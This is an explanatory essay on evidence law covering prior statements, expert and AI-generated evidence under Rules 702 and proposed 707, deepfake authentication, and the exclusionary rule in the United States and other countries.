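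An amendment removes the requirement of an oath and a formal proceeding. The drafters reasoned that the usual dangers are mostly absent because Ben is in court and lawyers can question him about both versions. Many states, including California, already allow this, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules approved the change by eight votes to one in May 2025. The committee also argued that an unrecorded remark is no harder to prove than any other unrecorded fact, and that a judge can take any difficulty into account under Rule 403.

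The Supreme Court of the United States (2026) adopted the amendment on April 8, effective December 1, 2026. As of October 2026, Congress could still stop it by passing a law. Once in force, it will govern new cases and, where just and practicable, cases already under way. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains that parties will be able to use such statements to prove facts, not only to attack the witness.

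Prosecutors will probably gain most from the American amendment, since witnesses often retract what they told the police. The right of confrontation is not an obstacle, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *California v. Green* (1970) that it is satisfied when the declarant testifies and faces full cross-examination. The amendment requires only cross-examination, whereas the Supreme Court of Canada, in *R. v. B. (K.G.)* (1993), looked for an oath, a video of the whole statement and a chance to cross-examine, or adequate substitutes for them.

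That safeguard is weakest when Ben denies having spoken to the police. Tom's lawyer can't ask him how he knew about the gun if he says he never mentioned one. Supporters of the change reply that a witness who disowns his statement has already given the defence all that a successful cross-examination could. This is true of Ben's own testimony, but the jury may believe the officer who says Ben made the statement, and the officer knows nothing about the gun.

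## Expert and machine evidence the listener cannot check

Unlike Ann's hairdresser, an expert witness can answer questions about everything she says, but jurors may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. Learned Hand, later a widely admired American judge, described the problem in a 1901 article. A party calls an expert because the jurors don't know enough to draw the right conclusion themselves. When two experts disagree, the court asks those same jurors to decide which one is right. Hand wanted neutral advisers to settle such disputes. Rule 706 lets federal judges appoint their own experts, but they rarely do.

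In a trial, each side chooses and pays its own experts. Suppose nine toxicologists in ten think a drug is harmless. An injured patient's lawyer will look for the tenth, the manufacturer will call one of the nine, and the jurors will see one expert on each side. Cross-examination can reveal who is paying each expert, but a fluent expert with a bad method may do better under it than a hesitant one with a good method. American judges therefore screen expert testimony before the jury hears it. Some ask what the expert's field thinks of her method, and others assess the method themselves.

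### From general acceptance to reliability

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeal court in Washington held that an expert's method must have gained "general acceptance" in its field. James Frye, whom a jury had convicted of murder, had wanted a psychologist to testify that he passed an early lie-detector test, which measured changes in blood pressure. The court upheld the trial judge's refusal to allow the testimony.

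Judges can apply this test without understanding blood pressure, because they only need to find out what the people who study it think. One weakness is that the test keeps out a sound new method until the field accepts it. Another is that the result depends on who counts as the field, since polygraph examiners accept the polygraph much more readily than academic psychologists do.

The Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children had serious birth defects, and their families blamed Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for nausea in pregnancy. More than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, had not shown that the drug caused birth defects. The families' eight experts relied on test-tube and animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of the human data.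 The lower courts had excluded their testimony under the old test.

The Supreme Court held that the judge must decide whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and fits the facts of the case. It suggested asking whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method errs, and whether the field accepts it. General acceptance became one consideration among several. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, feared that judges would have to become amateur scientists. He admitted that he didn't know what the majority meant when it said a theory's scientific status depends on its "falsifiability". The families lost again when the case returned to the appeal court.

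In 1999 the Court extended this duty to experts of every kind, and in 2000 rule-makers wrote it into Rule 702. Some states, including California and New York, still use a version of the older test. Furman recounts that even in federal courts, many judges and lawyers went on treating the new requirements as matters for the jury to weigh. A 2023 amendment to Rule 702 made explicit that the party offering an expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each requirement. The rule-makers now propose adding this standard of proof to Rule 104, which covers preliminary rulings on evidence in general.

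Suppose a street camera filmed the person who climbed out of the window. The police compare the image with 500,000 photographs, using a facial-recognition program that returns a list of possible matches, and Tom is on it. At Tom's trial, the prosecutor calls an engineer who knows the program. Rule 702 imposes four requirements:

- **The testimony must help the fact-finder.** If the film is so clear that jurors can compare the faces themselves, the engineer adds little. If Tom admits he was the man but says he lived there, she adds nothing.
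- **It must rest on sufficient facts or data.** One dark frame, with a few dozen pixels across the face, may not be enough.
- **It must come from reliable principles and methods.** The judge would want to know whether anyone has tested the program on similar images of known people, and how often it matched the wrong person.
- **The expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.** The program finds faces that look alike. If the engineer tells the jury that the man is Tom, she claims more than the program can show, however good it is.

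The 2023 amendment is aimed especially at forensic experts who overstate their conclusions, but an accurate figure can mislead just as badly. Suppose tests show that the program wrongly matches only one innocent face in 10,000. A search through 500,000 photographs will still produce about 50 false matches. If the burglar's photograph is also there and the program always recognises him, Tom is one of about 51 people on the list. Without other evidence, the chance that he is the burglar is about 2 percent. Jurors who hear only "one in 10,000" may think the chance is above 99 percent.

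### Evidence that sounds certain

The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar mistake in *People v. Collins* (1968). Someone had robbed an elderly woman in a Los Angeles alley. Witnesses described a blonde woman with a ponytail, who got into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache. Malcolm and Janet Collins fitted the description. At their trial, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain that the probability of several independent events all happening is the product of their separate probabilities. He then suggested a figure for each feature:

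| Feature | Prosecutor's figure |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Blonde woman | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |
| All six together | 1 in 12,000,000 |

The prosecutor had no evidence for any of these figures. The features weren't independent either, because most men with beards also have moustaches. If all of them did, the moustache would add nothing and the result would be 1 in 3 million. Even if the product were correct, it would give the chance that a randomly chosen couple would fit the description, not the chance that the Collinses were innocent. The court calculated that if 12 million couples might have committed the robbery, and at least one fitted the description, the chance that a second one did was about 40 percent.

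The court reversed Malcolm's conviction. It called mathematics "a veritable sorcerer in our computerized society" and feared that jurors would give the figure too much weight. It also thought few defence lawyers or jurors could be expected to see the basic flaw. This second reason matters more, since misleading evidence does less harm when the other side can explain what is wrong with it. The court didn't ban statistics from trials. DNA experts multiply probabilities in much the same way, but they use measured frequencies and have studied how independent the features are.

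Thirty years later, the US Supreme Court considered a machine with an air of certainty in *United States v. Scheffer* (1998). Edward Scheffer, an airman, had volunteered as a drug informant. An Air Force examiner gave him a polygraph test and found no sign of deception when he denied using drugs. A urine sample from the same period tested positive for methamphetamine. Scheffer wanted to use the polygraph result at his court-martial, but a military rule banned all such evidence. (By coincidence, it is also numbered 707, like the proposal on machine evidence discussed below.)

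The Court upheld the ban by eight votes to one, largely because scientists disagreed sharply about whether polygraphs work. Justice Clarence Thomas also argued that the "aura of infallibility" around the test could lead jurors to stop judging a witness's honesty for themselves. Only three colleagues joined that part of his opinion. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the other four in the majority, thought this argument underrated jurors. He also noted the tension between the government's wide use of polygraphs and its claim that they are too unreliable for court. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, citing research in which jurors weighed polygraph results alongside the other evidence instead of accepting them blindly.

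Thomas also overlooks how badly people detect lies unaided. If they are right 54 percent of the time, as Bond and DePaulo found, a juror's impression that a witness is honest has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. A polygraph that was right 70 percent of the time would have a ratio of about 2.3. A better argument for the ban is that a suspect could take private tests until he passed one and then show the court only that result. That argument didn't apply to Scheffer, because the government gave him his test, but a firm ban saves courts from having to decide in each case whether it applies.

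### How well judges screen science

In 2001 Sophia Gatowski and colleagues published a survey of 400 American state trial judges. Most supported the role of gatekeeper, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates. They did best on peer review and general acceptance, which most could explain. Those two criteria let judges rely on scientists' judgment, as the *Frye* test had asked them to do. The survey was based on interviews, and a judge who can't define an error rate might still recognise a bad one when a lawyer explains it.

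Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff tested judges more directly in 2000. They gave 144 Florida judges a description of a sexual harassment case in which an expert wanted to testify about a psychological study. Some judges read about a sound study, and others about one that lacked a proper control group, failed to separate two possible causes, or used an assistant who knew what result the researchers expected. Only about 17 percent of the judges would have admitted the testimony. Neither the flaws nor learning that the study had passed peer review made a reliable difference to their decisions.

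If that result is typical, judges reduce the amount of expert evidence without improving its quality. When half the studies that parties offer are flawed, half of those that judges admit will be flawed too. But the experiment had only a few dozen judges for each version, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The judges also had no opposing expert to point out the problems, though in a serious case they often would.

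Jurors don't seem much better at noticing these flaws. In 2009 McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriel Nunez gave 248 jury-eligible people a summary of a similar trial with the same kinds of flawed study. Participants rated the study without a control group lower than the sound one, but didn't rate the other two flawed studies lower, and none of the flaws affected their verdicts. Lora Levett and Kovera found in 2008 that an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but didn't help them tell good research from bad.

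Screening may also make jurors less careful. In 2009 N. J. Schweitzer and Michael Saks reported that mock jurors tend to assume a judge has checked expert evidence before they hear it, and that this assumption makes the evidence more persuasive. If the judge can't tell good science from bad, screening could lead jurors to trust flawed evidence more than they would have without it. Telling jurors what the judge did and didn't check might help.

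Judges became stricter after *Daubert*. When the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research body, asked federal judges about their latest civil trial with experts, 75 percent said in 1991 that they had admitted all the expert testimony, compared with 59 percent in 1998. But stricter judges don't necessarily make better decisions about what to admit, and judges have long admitted some weak science from prosecutors. In 2015 the FBI reported that its examiners had made erroneous statements about microscopic hair comparison in at least 90 percent of the trial transcripts it had reviewed. These were older cases, so they can't show how judges apply the present rule, but neither test had kept that testimony out.

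None of this suggests that judges understand science better than jurors, but judges can hold a hearing before the trial, read written arguments, take weeks to decide and see how other courts treated the same method. They must also usually explain their decisions to an appeal court. The case for making judges gatekeepers rests mostly on these procedures, so it is weaker when a judge has to rule in a few minutes during a trial.

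### Proposed Rule 707

Suppose the prosecutor in Tom's case calls no engineer, and the police officer who uploaded the image testifies that the program matched it to Tom. Because the officer isn't testifying as an expert, Rule 702 does not clearly apply. The engineer would have had to justify the program, but the officer can only explain how he used it. A party with a doubtful program might therefore do better without an expert. According to an abstract by Jeffrey Bellin, reprinted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer or a victim from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

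The advisory committee on evidence rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the draft, "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if that rule would apply to a human witness giving the same opinion. The published version exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and scales. The drafters' example was an AI diagnostic report offered to prove that a doctor had missed a disease, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. On May 2, 2025, the committee voted eight to one to publish the draft, with the Justice Department opposed.

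By the February 2026 deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three fully supported the rule, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The trial lawyers' association AAJ warned that the rule could set stricter requirements for location data and surveillance footage, which courts routinely admit. Others worried that poorer litigants could not afford the necessary experts. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) points out that companies may also refuse to reveal the training data and error rates a judge would need to see.

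Some critics worried instead that the rule would encourage parties to offer machine output without an expert by showing them how. The Justice Department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" in a letter, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The department thought existing rules were adequate and that the problem had not yet appeared in court. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that it already had, especially in criminal cases.

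On May 7, 2026, the committee considered three revised versions. All three replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", dropped the exemption for simple instruments and required a party to warn its opponent. They differed on whether a party must provide an expert. Members preferred the middle version, which would ordinarily require an expert to show the judge that the system is reliable but would allow other proof, such as convincing validation tests, in "exceptional circumstances". A stricter version would also have required the expert to testify at trial, where the other side could cross-examine her. A separate provision would exempt facts that courts already accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps.

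Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee that software used only to copy a phone's contents may need no expert. But if someone then uses an AI tool to find patterns in the messages or infer who knows whom, she said, the tool is doing an analyst's work and should have to meet the same test as an analyst. Her distinction is better than one based on the software's complexity, because it follows the reason for screening experts.

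The draft's official note says judges should ask whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators could examine it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the note says the judge should usually exclude that result, unless an expert can show through validation studies that the system rarely makes mistakes. The exception makes sense because Tom would learn more from a test of the program on dark street images of people who look like him than from an account of its inner workings. The note also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

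The committee agreed that the changes were large enough to require another round of public comment, but decided to hear from technologists and practising lawyers first. In June the committee above it, which had approved publication a year earlier, received Rule 707 only as an information item. At the hearing in Boston on October 15, the panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The draft's definition, taken from a 2020 statute, doesn't solve this because it covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people, which could describe a spreadsheet that forecasts sales.

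Observers disagree about whether the proposal is still viable. In his abstract, Bellin treats the published version as having failed, and his article proposes a solution based on hearsay. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Rule 707 was still a draft after the Boston meeting. The strongest argument for it is that it stops parties from avoiding an existing standard without setting a new one. But judges would still have to assess error rates and training data, a kind of task for which most judges in Gatowski's survey seemed ill-prepared.

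### Recordings that may be fake

Rule 707 would cover only output that a party admits came from AI. A deepfake is a fabricated recording or image that someone presents as genuine, so the question is whether it is authentic, which falls under Rule 901. That rule requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. Testimony from a witness who recognises the voice or face is usually enough, but a good imitation will deceive that witness too.

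The committee has drafted Rule 901(c) but has never published it for comment. A party who claims that an item is an AI fabrication would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. If Tom's lawyer merely said the burglary film was fake, nothing would change. If he showed that the file came from a device full of fabricated clips, the prosecutor would need more than an officer who recognised Tom's face. If the judge admitted the film anyway, the lawyer could still argue to the jury that it was fake.

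The draft rule would shift some decisions from jurors to judges and exclude some genuine evidence. Suppose a judge sees 100 disputed clips and correctly thinks each is 40 percent likely to be genuine. Under the present rule, many would reach a jury. Under the draft, the judge would exclude them all, losing 40 genuine clips to keep out 60 fakes. The draft makes sense only if jurors can't keep the doubt about such clips in mind, because jurors who did could still learn something from them. Furman, the committee's chair, thinks jurors find it hard to disregard a recording of a defendant doing something.

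Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Justice Department on the committee, asked how anyone could make the first showing if deepfakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, who drafts the committee's rules, answered that other signs can reveal a fake, such as the device it came from. Furman raised the opposite problem, that a defendant might make the first showing fairly easily with a sworn statement that he isn't the person in the video. Other members argued that courts have always dealt with forgeries and that presenting a deepfake is already a crime.

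The committee decided to wait mainly because few courts had yet had to deal with possible deepfakes. It also considered a Federal Judicial Center survey, in which only 15 of the 931 federal trial judges who responded had met a claim that evidence was a deepfake. But the survey counted only challenged evidence, some of which may have been genuine, and would miss any fakes that nobody challenged. At the Boston meeting, Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she did not expect any scientific way of detecting AI-generated images, according to N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA*. Devin Norder of Meta said that people could no longer tell the output of leading models from authentic material. If they are right, courts would see few challenges even if fakes were common.

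Another drawback of waiting is that American rule-making is slow. Even if the committee had published Rule 901(c) in the summer of 2026, it could not have taken effect before December 2028. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has moved faster. It is drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text due in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

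Courts have meanwhile managed with their existing powers. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) describes a Canadian case, *R. v. Flett*, in which the accused claimed that Snapchat videos showing them brandishing a handgun were deepfakes. The court rejected the claim because the accused had raised only the general possibility that AI was used, while a witness confirmed that the people in the videos looked as the accused had when arrested. Lawyers call the advantage dishonest people gain from doubts about whether evidence is real the "liar's dividend". Draft Rule 901(c) would limit it by requiring the challenger to present evidence of fabrication before the court inquires further.

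In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield*, a California judge permanently dismissed the case after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted fabricated videos. She could tell they were fake because the people in them spoke in a monotone, their mouths didn't match their words, and one appeared in colour against a black-and-white background. She was also suspicious of many other exhibits, but lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate them. If the videos had been better made, she would have had to rely on evidence of where the files came from. The draft rule would have required the plaintiffs to provide that evidence once someone had raised a real doubt.

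## Improperly obtained evidence: refusing information to change how it is gathered

Courts sometimes reject evidence because of how it was obtained, even when nobody thinks it is fake. Suppose police officers break into a man's flat without a warrant and find a kilogram of cocaine in his kitchen. The cocaine proves that he had drugs just as well as if they had come with a warrant, and jurors are no more likely to misread it. But an American judge will usually keep it out of his trial, because the officers violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches.

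The suppression rule is an extrinsic exclusion, meaning that its goal is something other than accuracy. Judges apply it even when the officers filmed the whole search and nobody disputes that the cocaine was the defendant's. Officers who ignore the law on searches may also plant drugs, but that risk doesn't explain why judges exclude the evidence in such cases.

The man's lawyer files a motion to suppress, usually before the trial, and the judge hears from the officers and decides whether the search was lawful. If it wasn't, the prosecutor generally can't prove guilt with the cocaine or with other evidence the search led to, such as a confession the man made when the police showed him the cocaine. Lawyers call this further evidence "fruit of the poisonous tree". But the prosecutor may use the cocaine to contradict him if he testifies that he has never touched drugs, and the rule doesn't normally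 apply in civil cases or at hearings to revoke parole. Courts would have no reason to accept the cocaine for these purposes if they thought it misleading.

### Three reasons for the rule

American courts most often justify excluding improperly obtained evidence as a deterrent. If illegal searches don't help to convict anyone, officers have less reason to make them. A court that cares only about deterrence should exclude evidence when this will improve future conduct enough to justify losing the evidence, regardless of whose flat the officers searched.

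Another reason to exclude improperly obtained evidence is that courts should not take part in the wrongdoing. Justice Louis Brandeis, dissenting in a 1928 wiretapping case, argued that a government that breaks the law to catch criminals breeds contempt for the law, and that judges should not help it. On this view, a judge should refuse evidence obtained through serious misconduct even if the refusal does not change how the police behave. But freeing an obviously guilty man may also damage respect for the courts, so the same concern can favour admitting the evidence.

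The remaining reason for exclusion is to put the person back where he would have been if the officers had obeyed the law. It applies even when they made an honest mistake, but only to the person whose rights they violated. Critics answer that nobody has a right to keep cocaine. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, complained in 1926 that "the criminal is to go free because the constable has blundered." Defenders reply that the criminal would also have gone free if the constable had obeyed the law and stayed outside.

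| How the police got the evidence | Deterrence | Keeping courts out of it | Restoring his position | American courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They reasonably relied on a warrant that a judge should not have issued | Admit | Probably admit | Exclude | Admit |
| They deliberately searched someone else's home | Exclude | Exclude | Admit | Admit |
| A private thief stole it and handed it over | Admit | Arguably exclude | Admit | Admit |
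| They searched illegally but would soon have found it lawfully | Disputed | Depends on the breach | Admit | Admit |

American courts admit the evidence in all four situations, though no single reason clearly justifies admitting it every time. The result in the second row is the hardest to defend. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), an investigator working with American tax officials stole a Bahamian banker's briefcase, and the officials photographed the papers inside. The papers helped convict one of the bank's customers. The Supreme Court let the conviction stand because the briefcase didn't belong to the customer. If suppression were meant only to deter misconduct, this would have been one of the strongest cases for it, since the officials had planned the theft.

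### From stolen letters to a bookkeeping error

Police officers and then a federal marshal searched the house of Fremont Weeks, accused of sending lottery tickets through the post, without a warrant. He asked the court to return the letters taken in the searches, but the prosecutor used them at his trial. In *Weeks v. United States* (1914), the Supreme Court held that the judge should have given them back. The Court reasoned that if courts could use such letters, the Fourth Amendment's protection "might as well be stricken from the Constitution". The decision therefore rested on returning what was wrongly taken as much as on deterring unlawful searches.

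*Weeks* bound only federal officials. By 1960 about half the states had adopted a similar rule, and the Court imposed one on the rest in *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961). Police in Cleveland had forced their way into Dollree Mapp's house. According to an extract from a later Supreme Court opinion, published by Oxford University Press, they kept out her lawyer, waved what the court concluded was a false warrant, handcuffed her and searched the house for obscene material.

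The Court began to narrow the rule in *United States v. Leon* (1984). California police had searched several homes under a judge's warrant that higher courts later found unjustified. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court admitted the drugs police found. It reasoned that the mistake was the judge's, that judges have no stake in convictions, and that suppressing evidence would teach nothing to an officer who had reasonably relied on the warrant. This good-faith exception doesn't cover an officer who misled the judge, a judge who rubber-stamped the request, or a warrant so poorly supported or so defective that no reasonable officer would have relied on it.

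Bennie Dean Herring's case extended this reasoning to mistakes by the police themselves. An Alabama officer arrested him on a warrant listed in a neighbouring county's computer and found drugs and a gun. According to UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, the officer learned within minutes that the warrant had been recalled and that nobody had recorded this. *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2009) describes the appeal court's view that suppressing the evidence would do little to deter "a negligent failure to act, not a deliberate or tactical choice".

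The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. In *Herring v. United States*, Chief Justice John Roberts (2009) wrote that evidence should be suppressed only if the police conduct was deliberate enough for suppression to deter it and blameworthy enough to justify losing the evidence. That generally means deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, and sometimes repeated or systemic carelessness. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied for the dissenters that people held liable for carelessness tend to take more care, a basic premise of the law of accidents. Her argument is strong for record-keeping, because a police department can decide how often to check its database. But a single error is a poor sign of a badly run system, and the majority's rule can still suppress evidence when errors recur.

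In *Utah v. Strieff* (2016), an officer stopped a man illegally, discovered an outstanding traffic warrant, arrested him and found drugs. The Court admitted the drugs because the warrant sufficiently separated them from the illegal stop. The Nation's *Sonia Sotomayor’s Epic Dissent Explains What’s at Stake* reports her objection that a warrant for an unpaid parking ticket would now excuse a violation of the Fourth Amendment. She pointed out that 16,000 people had outstanding warrants in Ferguson, Missouri, a town of 21,000. Where warrants are that common, an officer who stops people at random has a good chance of finding a lawful reason to search them. The majority said it might treat deliberate stops of this kind differently, but a defendant may find it hard to prove what an officer intended.

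### Recent decisions

The Supreme Court's 2026 decisions left these limits in place. The most important, *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), arose from a 2019 robbery in which a man took $195,000 from a Virginia credit union. Police obtained a warrant requiring Google to supply data about phones within 150 metres. Google sent anonymous records for 19 users. The police looked more closely at nine of them and then had three identified, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. Six justices agreed that obtaining his location data was a search. They left it to the appeal court to decide whether the warrant was valid and whether the good-faith exception applied.

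Chatrie had also asked the court to suppress the evidence that the data led to. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, noted that this could include a gun matching the robber's, nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the bank teller, and a confession. Evidence of guilt is rarely stronger than this, which is why Chatrie wanted it suppressed and why suppressing it would do so much harm.

He will probably not get it. Seven judges of the appeal court had earlier thought the police conducted a search, but according to the ABA Journal, six of them would have admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) also says the exception will probably apply. Alito therefore called the decision advisory. The majority answered that the appeal court could reconsider the exception, and that *Leon* allowed judges to settle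 what the Fourth Amendment requires before asking about good faith. Settling that question first guides officers in later cases without excluding the evidence in this one. But a defendant has little reason to raise a new question if winning it won't keep anything out of his trial, so courts may get fewer chances to give such guidance.

The Supreme Court did not reach the question of suppression in *Case v. Montana*, decided in January. Police entered William Case's home without a warrant after his former girlfriend told them he had threatened suicide. Prosecutors charged him with assaulting an officer during the encounter. He asked the trial court to suppress evidence from the entry, but the justices unanimously found the entry lawful because the officers reasonably feared for his life (Fritze, 2026, *Supreme Court backs Montana police who entered a home without warrant*).

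The federal wiretap statute has a separate suppression rule, which shows the effect a different rationale can have. SCOTUSblog's *Grayson v. United States* quotes the rule, under which "no part of the contents" of an intercepted conversation may be used if disclosing them would violate the statute. Prosecutors had used a video-call recording in which Ashley Grayson offered to pay for a murder. An appeals court had allowed this under a "clean-hands" exception, which let the government use an illegal recording it had not helped make.

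That exception makes sense if the aim is to deter the police, but not if it is to prevent the harm of playing a private conversation in court. The government conceded in 2026 that the statute contains no such exception, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for reconsideration. Alito (2026) dissented in *Ashley Grayson v. United States*, arguing that the recording made no difference because Grayson had described the same call to the FBI and admitted making the offer.

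State courts have narrowed the rule too. In *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to suppress evidence merely because officers with a valid warrant had not announced themselves and waited long enough before entering. In June 2026, the Florida Supreme Court similarly held that breaking the state's own announcement law doesn't justify suppression when officers have a valid warrant. Quinlan (2026) reports in *Fla. Justices 'Recede' From Opinion On Forced-Entry Evidence* that the ruling retreated from one of the court's earlier decisions.

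### Courts that weigh each case

Most other countries have never treated suppression as the normal response to an illegal search. An English judge said in 1861 that it didn't matter how evidence was obtained, and that "if you steal it even, it would be admissible". Section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 softened that position by letting a judge refuse prosecution evidence if, given all the circumstances, including how the police got it, admitting it would make the proceedings too unfair.

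English judges use this power more readily for confessions than for objects. In *R v Mason* (1988), police falsely told a suspect and his solicitor that they had found his fingerprint on a piece of glass from the crime scene. He confessed, and the Court of Appeal held that the trial judge should have excluded the confession. In *R v Khan* (1996), police secretly attached a listening device to a house without statutory authority, and the House of Lords admitted the recording even though it was almost the whole prosecution case. The suspect in *Khan* had spoken freely, whereas the deception in *Mason* had undermined the legal advice meant to protect the suspect. The test concerns fairness at trial rather than police discipline, so it offers little protection to someone whose home the police searched illegally.

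In *R. v. Wray* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a judge could not exclude reliable evidence merely because admitting it would bring the justice system into disrepute. Since 1982, section 24(2) of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms has required judges to exclude evidence that officials obtained by violating the Charter if admitting it would have that effect.

*R. v. Grant* (2009) set out how judges should decide whether to exclude improperly obtained evidence. They consider how serious the officials' misconduct was, how much it affected the accused person's protected interests, and how much society would gain from a trial on the merits. The reliability and importance of the evidence count under the third factor, so reliable physical evidence has an advantage over a doubtful confession. Judges are also supposed to consider the long-term reputation of the justice system,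 not public anger over a particular acquittal.

In Grant's case, police in Toronto had stopped a young man on the street and questioned him until he admitted carrying a gun. The court found that they had detained him illegally and should have told him of his right to a lawyer. It still admitted the gun, mainly because the law on when questioning becomes detention had been unclear. On the same day, in *R. v. Harrison*, the court excluded 35 kilograms of cocaine. An officer had stopped a car without good reason, searched it and then given misleading evidence about why. His behaviour was much worse than that of the police in Grant's case, although on quantity alone society might seem to have had more to lose from excluding the cocaine.

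Canadian judges have discretion to admit improperly obtained evidence, but they still often exclude it. Counts of reported decisions since *Grant* generally show that judges who found a violation excluded the evidence well over half the time. Reported decisions are not a random sample, however, and prosecutors may have dropped some of the weakest cases.

For most violations, German courts also weigh the seriousness of the breach against the public interest in solving the crime. But a statute bars statements that officials obtained by methods such as ill-treatment or deception, even if the accused person agrees to their use. In 1964 the Federal Court of Justice refused to let prosecutors use a woman's diary to convict her of perjury. In 1989 the Constitutional Court split four to four over whether courts could use a man's private notes to convict him of killing a woman, so his conviction stood.

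When courts weigh the seriousness of the crime, they are most likely to forgive the police for breaking the rules in serious cases, which are also the cases where the police are under most pressure to break them. In German trials, the professional judges who decide the facts have usually seen the file, so they exclude an item by reaching and justifying their verdict without relying on it. Their ability to do that is as doubtful as jurors' ability to disregard something when told to.

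### How many cases the rule loses

A 1982 study by the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, reported that search problems explained 4.8 percent of the felony cases that California prosecutors refused to take in the late 1970s. Thomas Davies pointed out in 1983 that these cases made up only about 0.8 percent of all felony arrests.

Davies then added the cases that police dropped and those later lost in court. He estimated that illegal searches prevented the prosecution or conviction of between 0.6 and 2.35 percent of people arrested for felonies. For drug arrests, where the case often depends on the seized object, the range was 2.8 to 7.1 percent. The Supreme Court cited these figures in *Leon* but stressed that small percentages can still represent many people. For every million people arrested for felonies, the upper estimate would mean 23,500 lost cases.

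These figures leave out some losses. A prosecutor with a doubtful search may accept a plea to a lesser crime, which doesn't count as a lost case. On the other hand, some of the evidence would never have turned up if the officers had obeyed the law, so a perfectly effective system of fines for officers would lose it too. The suppression rule itself adds losses mainly when the police could easily have obtained a warrant but didn't bother. The figures also predate the good-faith exception, which has probably reduced the losses.

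### Whether it deters

In a 1970 study, Dallin Oaks, then a law professor, compared Cincinnati police records from before and after *Mapp*. He found little sign that the decision had changed arrests or seizures for crimes that depend heavily on searches, such as gambling and drug offences. He acknowledged that his data could neither prove nor disprove deterrence, though he thought the rule had failed to directly deter illegal searches. Records from one city can't settle the question, and arrests need not fall if officers make the same ones with better paperwork.

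Raymond Atkins and Paul Rubin used a stronger design in 2003. *Mapp* forced a new rule on about half the states but changed little in the others, which already had such a rule. Atkins and Rubin compared how crime rates moved in the two groups and estimated that the decision increased larceny by about 4 percent, burglary by 6, robbery by 8 and assault by 18, with larger effects in suburbs. The comparison assumes that crime would otherwise have followed the same course in both groups, which is uncertain for the 1960s, when crime was rising quickly and unevenly. The large figure for assault is also suspicious, because assault cases rarely depend on searches for evidence and police departments recorded assaults differently.

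If Atkins and Rubin are right, the rule probably changed how police behaved. Davies's figures suggest that it freed too few people to raise robbery by 8 percent directly, so the increase would have to come mostly from officers searching less. Critics therefore can't easily argue both that the rule doesn't deter and that it caused a large rise in crime. They could argue that it deterred lawful searches as well as unlawful ones, which would be a harm, but crime rates can't show whether the searches that stopped were lawful.

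The best evidence of what officers do comes from watching them. In a study Jon Gould and Stephen Mastrofski published in 2004, trained observers accompanied officers in a medium-sized American city and recorded 115 searches. The researchers judged about 30 percent of them unconstitutional. Almost none of these would have come to a court's attention, usually because the officers found nothing or let the person go, so studies based on court files miss most illegal searches. The exclusionary rule also gives officers little reason to hold back if they only want to confiscate drugs or assert control of a street.

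Court files can also be misleading. After *Mapp*, New York officers testified more often that suspects had dropped drugs on the ground, where an officer may pick them up without searching anyone. Some suspects may have started dropping drugs, but many people believe that some officers changed their testimony instead of their conduct. A fall in successful motions to suppress could likewise mean that police are obeying the law, lying about it or benefiting from a new exception.

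### Who pays for the violation

When a judge suppresses illegally seized cocaine, the officer keeps his salary and may never hear about the ruling. The defendant benefits, and the public bears the risk that he will commit another crime. If officers illegally search a home and find nothing, the resident gets no help, because there is no trial from which to exclude evidence. These are good reasons to prefer a remedy that penalizes the officer and compensates innocent people.

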